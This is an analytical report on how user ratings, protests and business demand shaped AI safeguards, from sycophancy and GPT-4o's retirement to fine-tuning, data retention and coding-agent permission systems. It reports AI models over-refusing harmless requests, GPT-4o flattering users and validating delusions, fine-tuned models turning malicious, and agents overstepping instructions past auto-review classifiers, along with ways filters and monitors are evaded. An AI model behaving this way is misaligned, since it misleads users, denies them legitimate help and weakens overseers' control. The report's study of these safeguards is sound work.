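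In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, and then chose which to continue with. They chose the flattering AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

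More flattery doesn't always bring better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants were most satisfied with an AI that behaved as usual, rating it 4.41 on average, compared with 3.76 for one instructed to be objective. But they exchanged about as many messages with the objective AI (3.57 on average) as with the ordinary one (3.38). A provider that looked only at ratings would see a problem with the objective AI that didn't show up in usage.

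### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how user approval helped a bad update reach the public. In April 2025 it prepared a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately.

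The combined version did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the good results, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was "the wrong call".

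The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said it was concerned about users' mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

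OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the thumbs signal. A few days earlier, the company had said it "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its developer forum.

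This is good evidence that user ratings can outweigh staff's doubts at a large provider, but weaker evidence about refusals, because OpenAI didn't report that the update made the model answer more dangerous requests. User feedback also helped reveal the mistake within days, although many people liked GPT-4o's warmth enough to protest when OpenAI removed it that August. After the failure, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when user tests looked good.

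### When users are right to object

Many refusals deserve a bad rating. In Pasch's Arena data, 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds did not trigger OpenAI's automated check for harmful content. They included harmless jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The check misses some harmful requests, so 70% isn't an exact rate of over-refusal. Voters were more accepting of ethical refusals when the check flagged a request for help with something illegal, choosing them 15% of the time, compared with 7% when it flagged nothing.

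To measure over-refusal, researchers write harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count how many a model declines. XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025) are two early benchmarks of this type. Researchers also need to test the model on harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would have no over-refusals.

Some recent models still refuse many harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 91.7% of the harmless requests and all of the borderline ones, while Mistral Large 3 declined only 0.6% of all requests, so neither model distinguished much between the two kinds. The test included only 12 harmless requests, each repeated five times, and the results depended heavily on wording. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% when the researchers framed the same requests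 differently.

Newer models did better in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tested reasoning about laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% and scored zero on each request it refused. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't prove that Anthropic fixed the problem between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

Any improvement may not last. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models choose between gambles and certain rewards, excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model refused so many questions. Opus 5 refused none. On one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain reward came first. The order of the options has nothing to do with danger, so a customer who met this behaviour would have good reason to complain.

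### Answering in part

A provider can make a refusal less annoying without granting the whole request. If someone asks how to defeat a shop's security tags, a model could explain in general terms how the tags work and suggest ways to prevent theft, but leave out how to remove one.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial answers, which gave general information without actionable detail, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's intent made almost no difference to the reactions. That is convenient for providers, but it suggests that people with bad intentions may like partial answers too, so higher satisfaction doesn't show that the answers are safe.

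OpenAI has adopted a version of this approach. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to base its response on whether the answer would be safe, rather than on whether the user seemed to mean harm. Training penalised unsafe answers according to their severity and rewarded help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier model, on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, that its mistakes were less serious and that it was much more helpful.

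*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes that a model should still refuse the requests it already refuses, but explain why and offer something constructive. This would address some of the dissatisfaction in the Arena votes, where longer ethical refusals won more often, without the model partly complying with the request.

OpenAI's comparison is the most direct evidence that a provider can cut over-refusal without answering more harmful requests, but OpenAI was testing its own method. Independent evidence is less clear. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. The study counted refusals as harmless, so a model could score well on safety by refusing often. A better test would give successive versions of a model the same harmless and harmful requests and check how much a criminal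 could do with each partial answer. User ratings can't replace that check, because a criminal would rate a useful answer highly.

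## Consumer protests that restored or loosened models

Consumers can influence providers by complaining together in public, as well as by rating answers. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. That August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it about a day later after users complained publicly. Six months later, OpenAI retired the model despite a larger protest.

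### Six days in August

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) describes it as two models, one fast and one that reasons at length before answering, with a router that chooses between them for each request. Accounts that received GPT-5 lost eight older models, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users.

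Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that ChatGPT users had no transition period when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Even their old GPT-4o conversations continued in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, where OpenAI announces retirements in advance. OpenAI did have a good reason to simplify the model menu, because many people faced with names like o3 and o4-mini had stayed with the default and never tried the stronger models.

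A Reddit thread titled "GPT-5 is horrible" soon had more than 4,000 comments, according to *Ars Technica* (2025). On Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of his staff took questions on Reddit. The loss of GPT-4o was the most common complaint, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, and one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others found GPT-5 cold, or said the router had disrupted their work. Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

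Around noon in California that Friday, Altman replied that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to Plus, one of ChatGPT's paid plans, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. He also said the router had broken for part of Thursday, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. By Monday, Plus subscribers could switch GPT-4o back on in their settings. On Tuesday, 12 August, OpenAI returned it to the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. Free users, who made up most of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users, didn't get it back.

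According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman wrote that people were more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly removing models they relied on for work had been a mistake. OpenAI (2026) later said that some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

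Neither explanation mentions cancellations, and OpenAI did not say how many there were. Altman's first promise came too soon for the company to have lost much revenue, although it could presumably see cancellations arriving. Meanwhile, developers' API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours, according to a post by Altman that Willison (2025) reproduced. In Hirschman's terms, the protest looks more like voice than exit, but a subscriber who complains is also warning that they may leave. OpenAI may have limited the restoration to subscribers to protect subscription revenue, or because it was short of computing capacity.

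### Attachment, disrupted work and no warning

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August that used the hashtag #keep4o. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, with 6% counted in both groups. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow. Another had named their chatbot Rui and felt that the chatbot was no longer Rui without GPT-4o.

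People also objected to having no choice. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. The figure was 52% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings when they write for an audience.

Still, these complaints are reasonable. Someone who had spent months learning how to get good work out of GPT-4o lost much of the benefit overnight. Willison relays the academic Casey Fiesler's point that a chatbot probably should be more careful with people who depend on it for life advice, but that suddenly taking away that support may also hurt them. Platformer argues that providers should give at least several months' notice unless a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. Notice doesn't remove the attachment,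 however. Anthropic gave two months' warning before it shut off some Claude 3 models, and about 200 people still held a funeral for them in San Francisco.

### Whether OpenAI loosened a safeguard

OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August without announcing any change to its safety rules. But by OpenAI's own account, the model was less safe for some users. Shortly before launching GPT-5, the company had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also presented reduced unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning that its behaviour didn't match what its makers should want, and hoped it would die soon.

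Subscribers who went back to GPT-4o gave up some protection. Because they were also the people at greatest risk, this mostly shifted a decision to them. The argument for letting customers decide is weaker when the possible harm is delusion, because a deluded person may be unable to judge whether the model is making things worse, and their family may also suffer.

Altman told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). Of 700 million users, 1% would be 7 million people and 0.1% would be 700,000. There is little independent evidence. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, which found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. But people choose which conversations to post,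 so the analysis can't show how common the problem is.

### Routing sensitive conversations

Other complaints pushed OpenAI towards tighter limits. Bellan (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that the company was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The suit alleges that OpenAI is responsible, but the boy's use of ChatGPT does not by itself establish what caused his death. Bellan describes the company's new safety features as a response to incidents in which ChatGPT had validated users' delusions.

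In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would send a conversation to a reasoning model when its system detected signs such as acute distress, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI had found in testing that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. Parents would also be able to link their account to a teenager's, control some features and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. One lawsuit can cost a provider far more than one lost subscription, so a few people who say that a model harmed them can have more influence than a few dissatisfied customers.

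In late September, subscribers noticed that another model was answering some of the messages they sent to GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing this routing on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder noted that this category covers much more than acute distress. A user's investigation, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, claims that some messages were going to a model that OpenAI had not documented.

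Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users were furious and could not turn the routing off. One user argued that adults should choose the model that suits their own tolerance for risk. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a Plus subscriber complained that they could not lock a chat to GPT-4o, the model they were paying for.

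Unlike the August protest, this one was aimed at a safeguard, and it achieved less. On 3 October, OpenAI began sending most of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress, and it now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did. Users got faster replies, but the notes don't mention any way to opt out.

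OpenAI conceded more on its other router, which chose between fast and reasoning models for general requests. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. But reasoning can take minutes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that, according to a source familiar with the matter, the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. OpenAI rolled it back. The company also had a financial motive, since reasoning models are expensive to run.

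If the source is right, people who used ChatGPT less had more effect than those who protested against the safety routing. In January 2026, OpenAI also shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a paid model, spent on a problem because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Shorter reasoning may reduce safety if reasoning models do follow guidelines more reliably, although OpenAI's results with GPT-5 Instant suggest that training can compensate for this in conversations about distress.

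### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because only paying customers had the option. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The safety routing may also have reduced demand, since people who wanted GPT-4o for emotional conversations could no longer count on getting it.

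Consumers had 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty". Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. When OpenAI announced further retirements in May 2026, it gave consumers more notice, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. The protests may have contributed to this change, but OpenAI has not said so.

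Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, but OpenAI went ahead anyway, so the number of posts can't explain why the August protest succeeded and the February one failed. In August, OpenAI had taken GPT-4o from all its paying users at once, while by February few of them still used it. OpenAI probably cared more about how many customers it might lose than about how much they posted. It may also have been less willing by then to keep a model it considered bad for some users.

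The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about one for every 110,000 weekly ChatGPT users based on the August figure. The number of unhappy users must be larger, since most people don't post their grievances under a hashtag. But these accounts averaged almost ten posts each, which can make a small group look larger than it is.

Most of the protesters weren't asking OpenAI to loosen a safeguard. Wu found specific demands in 27,560 posts, and a post could contain more than one. In 46% of these posts, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they wanted it to keep or restore GPT-4o. In 21%, they wanted OpenAI to stop interfering with the model's behaviour, including through routing and safety mechanisms. Those posts made up 10% of all the posts clear enough to analyse, and some were objections to changes that had nothing to do with safety. These percentages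 are provisional, because Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts and has so far checked its reliability only on users' reasons for wanting GPT-4o, not on their demands.

Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another provider. Lai also found few people who described switching. This may mean that attached users rarely leave, since a competitor can't sell them GPT-4o. But people who did leave had less reason to keep posting, so a study of protesters will tend to miss them.

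### Restrictions on sexual and romantic conversation

Users of the companion app Replika had already protested a restriction in 2023, when the app removed erotic role-play. Lai cites a case study in which users felt betrayed and described the change as equivalent to their companion's death. Many GPT-4o users reacted in much the same way to losing a whole model, although Replika users still had the app. This gives providers a reason to decide on such restrictions early, before people form a relationship with a less restricted version.

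OpenAI has moved towards fewer restrictions. In August 2025, Altman mocked companies that make "Japanese anime sex bots" and told reporters, "You will not see us do that." A month later he set out a principle of treating adult users like adults, which included allowing flirtatious talk if they asked for it. In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI said it was making progress on a version of ChatGPT for people over 18. It also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy answers, which it said users had complained about. It didn't say how many had complained or whether any had left. Its model release notes through 28 May 2026 don't list a launch of the adult version, but they mostly cover models and might omit a new setting.

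Unlike the return of GPT-4o, an adult version of ChatGPT would loosen a safeguard, though it would mainly let most adults decide for themselves. To protect children, OpenAI has introduced software in most markets that estimates whether a user is under 18. In December 2025, it also added principles for teenagers to the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT should refuse sexualised role-play with them. The software will sometimes make mistakes. Adults it takes for children will lose access to something they want and may well complain, but children it takes for adults probably won't. If OpenAI adjusts the software in response to complaints, it will therefore tend to let more children use the adult version.

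## Business demand for fine-tuning and adjustable filters

Businesses that find a model too strict usually ask the provider for different settings rather than campaign in public, and they often have good reasons. Hospital staff routinely ask about overdoses and injuries. Content-moderation teams have to show the model the threats and hateful posts they want sorted. Security firms search their clients' networks for weaknesses, as a criminal would before breaking in. Filters built for the general public will block some of this work, because the wording of a request often doesn't show who is asking or why.

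A business may be able to adjust a model's filters, train the model further on its own data, or apply for capabilities that the provider withholds from the public. It can also ask the provider to keep no record of its requests. In 2026, demand for this led Anthropic to change a safeguard it had introduced less than three months earlier.

### Adjusting the filters

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. As of 2025, Azure's filters graded text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default they blocked anything of medium or high severity. Customers could make the filters stricter, or loosen them to block only high-severity material, without approval. To turn them off, customers had to apply to Microsoft and explain their intended use. Microsoft also ran a system that monitored for abuse, and customers needed separate approval to change it. A content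 moderation team allowed to turn off the filters could therefore still lose access if someone on the team misused the model.

Google gave developers similar control over several of the filters on its Gemini models, but not over built-in protections against harms such as child sexual abuse. In both cases the provider let customers decide about material that might offend or upset their own users, but kept more control over material likely to harm other people.

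### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a customer's own data, changes the model itself, while loosening a filter does not. A hospital might fine-tune a model on several thousand discharge letters to teach it the hospital's house style. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it ran customers' training data through automated checks for unsafe content.

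Those checks can miss a problem, because harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless sets of instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that the model fulfilled rose from about 5% to about a third. For Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from under 1% to between 15% and 20%. A plausible explanation is that the new examples only showed the model following instructions. Mixing some refusals into the data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

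Training on flawed data can also change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with undisclosed security holes, and the model then gave malicious or disturbing answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the training requests included an explanation that the insecure code was for a class. Few companies would choose such data deliberately, but a company that trained a model on its old code could include many security holes without knowing it.

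These experiments used models that providers have since replaced, and newer ones may be less likely to lose their refusals after fine-tuning. The hospital would probably not notice weakened refusals, since its doctors have no reason to ask for help with a crime. The weakened refusals would matter more if the hospital used the same model in a public symptom checker. The provider can find the problem more easily, because it can give the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers.

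### Vetted access to cyber and biology capabilities

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards pass requests in certain risky areas of computer security or biology to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those areas, and customers have to apply for it.

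Anthropic has two programmes that relax some safeguards for approved users. The Cyber Verification Program gives people who do defensive security work access to some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add the Mythos models soon after the September 2026 launch. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets professional researchers use Mythos 5.1 for biology, with every other safeguard still in place. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the second programme and enrol its first participants. At launch, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The announcement doesn't specify what evidence applicants must provide or how closely Anthropic monitors their work after approval.

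Vetting customers addresses the weakness of applying a single risk limit to everyone. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 requests from the public and 1,000 from approved laboratories all get the same medium risk score. Fifty of the public requests are malicious, but only one of the laboratory requests is. Blocking all 2,000 would stop the 51 malicious requests but also 1,949 harmless ones.

If the provider blocks only the public's requests, it still stops 50 of the malicious ones and spares the laboratories 999 mistaken refusals. The advantage shrinks if a criminal can pass the vetting or steal an approved researcher's password.

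Anthropic also changed the safeguards on the public model, and presented the change as a response to customer feedback. Its newer biology safeguards interrupt harmless questions about basic biology and medicine 85% less often than the ones it launched with Fable 5. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards.

The 60% figure combines the effects of two changes. Anthropic made the safeguards more accurate, but it also began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, though still not help with exploiting them. If the old safeguards interrupted a programmer ten times a month, three of them during such searches, permitting the searches would remove three interruptions even if the filter were no more accurate. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them, but attackers look for them too. Anthropic had outside organisations test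 the new safeguards and reported no critical way around them. Those tests can't show how much harm people might do with the help now permitted.

### Why Anthropic began keeping records

Many regulated businesses had come to expect zero data retention, under which a provider checks each request and answer and then discards them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models and began keeping requests to those models, and the answers, for 30 days on every platform that sold the models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

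Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, if a filter wrongly lets through one harmful request in a hundred, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that deletes each request immediately may see only isolated failures. Stolen passwords are similarly hard to detect because a thief's individual requests can look like an employee's.

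By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the records. A small group of approved reviewers could open flagged conversations, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did. The company deleted unflagged records after 30 days, but flagged material could stay for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Anthropic argued that it needed to keep records for "a meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out, not that the period had to be 30 days.

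Many business customers accepted the reasoning but still couldn't use the models. A bank that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify its clients, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage. Other rules restrict who may read privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. These customers were willing to have suspicious activity reviewed, but they wanted their own staff to do it.

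### How customers got the rule changed

OpenAI offered them an alternative. On 19 August it said it could safely serve its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out in September, but eligible customers could already get zero retention.

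The next day, an Anthropic employee appeared to confirm reports that the company would let customers hold the records themselves, as described in The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic announced the arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. OpenAI's offer may have affected when Anthropic made the plan public, but it can't have been the plan's original cause, because Anthropic had by then spent months working on the design with eight members of a group that represents large financial institutions.

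More than 100 customers contributed to Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system and a quarter of the Fortune 100. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Wells Fargo says the system gives it "exactly what we asked for", which comes close to a conditional purchase. Smaller firms had less say. They can apply for the system, but Anthropic decides who is eligible, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* sign-up page does not guarantee access.

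An early version of Anthropic's zero data retention option was due on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep their requests and answers for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records from time to time for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with the relevant details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the records behind it.

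The new system keeps most of the automated detection and moves the human judgement to the customer. The interim arrangement gave up more, because from September eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system reached them. Anthropic described this exemption as a way to make the transition smooth. It had argued, however, that checking each request separately and deleting it was not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. By that reasoning, it accepted weaker protection for its customers and other people for nearly three months.

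### Whether Anthropic lost customers

Anthropic expected to lose business over the June rule. Metz quotes a company report acknowledging that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Anthropic imposed it anyway, which is evidence that a provider will sometimes accept a commercial risk to keep a safeguard. It is harder to judge how long Anthropic would have kept the rule without an alternative design.

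The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October also discusses the data retention issues with Fable, on page 49, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. He lists them among several possible reasons for what he considers a disappointing third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI and a seasonal dip in use. Revenue still grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz doesn't separate the effects of these possible causes, so it's unclear from his account how many customers left over retention, or whether any large ones did.

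Some customers who objected to the data retention rule may have stayed with Anthropic and used a different model. The company did not apply the rule to the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. A bank that moved its work from Fable to Opus would have paid for a less capable model but would not have counted as a lost customer, so total revenue would be a poor measure of what the rule cost Anthropic.

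### When customization makes a model safer

Customers also use these controls to make models stricter. A company that sells homework help to children can set its filters to block more than the default, and a bank can limit its chatbot to discussing accounts. Anthropic reports that businesses, which have long monitored their employees for wrongdoing, wanted help monitoring AI agents too. Without adjustable settings, a provider would have to apply the same level of strictness to children and security firms.

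A customer's own reviewers may also judge an alert better than the provider's. If software flags a drug company's burst of requests about a toxin, the company's security team can find out within minutes whether a project on that toxin began last week, while Anthropic's reviewers would see only the text of the requests. The company also has strong reasons to act if the requests came from a thief using a stolen password, who may be after its secrets.

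A customer has less reason to report flagged activity when the activity is profitable, or when reporting it would embarrass the people who review the alerts. A security firm whose employee used the model against a stranger's network might prefer to handle the matter quietly. Anthropic would know that its software had raised an alert but would have to rely on the firm to explain what had happened.

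## Demand for agents that act without asking permission

Programmers who are tired of an agent's permission prompts can switch them off and keep using the same product, whereas customers who dislike a refusal have to complain, negotiate or go elsewhere. Providers can see this in their usage data even though these programmers neither complain nor leave. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by letting a program approve actions in the user's place.

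### Why prompts are costly

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks one to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent first plans to search the payment code, write a test that reproduces the fault, and fix the fault. It then proposes an action, such as a command that runs the shop's existing tests. The product displays the command and waits. Once the programmer approves, the agent runs the command, reads the result and chooses its next step. If some software is missing, the agent asks to install it, and the loop starts again.

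A permission prompt lets the user catch a mistake before it does damage. If the agent proposes to run its test on the shop's live payment system instead of a copy, the user can refuse before the test charges customers again.

A programmer who gets 100 permission prompts a day and spends five seconds on each loses about eight minutes. The interruptions probably waste more time than that. The agent stops until the user answers, so a prompt that appears just after the user leaves for lunch can delay the work by an hour. A user who is busy with something else also has to recall what the agent was doing before judging the command. Five seconds is rarely enough to check a long command, and at thirty seconds each, the same prompts would take 50 minutes.

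### How people respond to prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Attentive users would do the same if only 3% of the prompts were bad, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

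Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make an alternative to prompts the default. Still, people would have to be far more careful in real work for prompts to offer much protection.

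Other users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Some of these rules covered very little, but 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything.

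Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight, since they may be watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

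That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of attention to danger. Users interrupted most often to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the increase may also be because users who have switched off prompts can't click "no" and have to interrupt instead. Interrupting doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a database. Only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its API appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that took 1,000 actions would take about eight that nobody could undo.

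People also seem to supervise agents less when the work is harder. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest API tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic estimated these figures with its own model and could not see whether customers reviewed the work later.

### Isolation and automatic review

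An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits what an agent can reach. The programmer could give the agent a copy of the shop's code and some invented customers, and let it work without an internet connection and without asking permission. But the agent will eventually need to download software or update the real shop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

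Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox and requests approval when it needs to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that users who disliked the frequent requests could choose Full Access, which removed both the requests and the oversight. In April 2026 OpenAI added a third option, Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or denies each request after looking at the planned action and recent context. After a denial, the main agent must find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the limits of the sandbox stay the same. Sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users approve,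 so its value as a safeguard depends on whether it denies the right 1%.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, lets Claude Code read files and edit those in the user's project without review. For most other actions, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second, slower check reasons about whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A separate check scans web pages and files for planted instructions (prompt injection). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

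The second check shows how demand for fewer interruptions affected the design. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate with both checks could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

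In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

Anthropic's choice is defensible, because a safeguard that blocked one harmless action in twelve would probably lead many users to turn all safeguards off again. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Its effect on a user's safety depends on what the user did before. It is a clear improvement for someone who skipped all prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully read every command.

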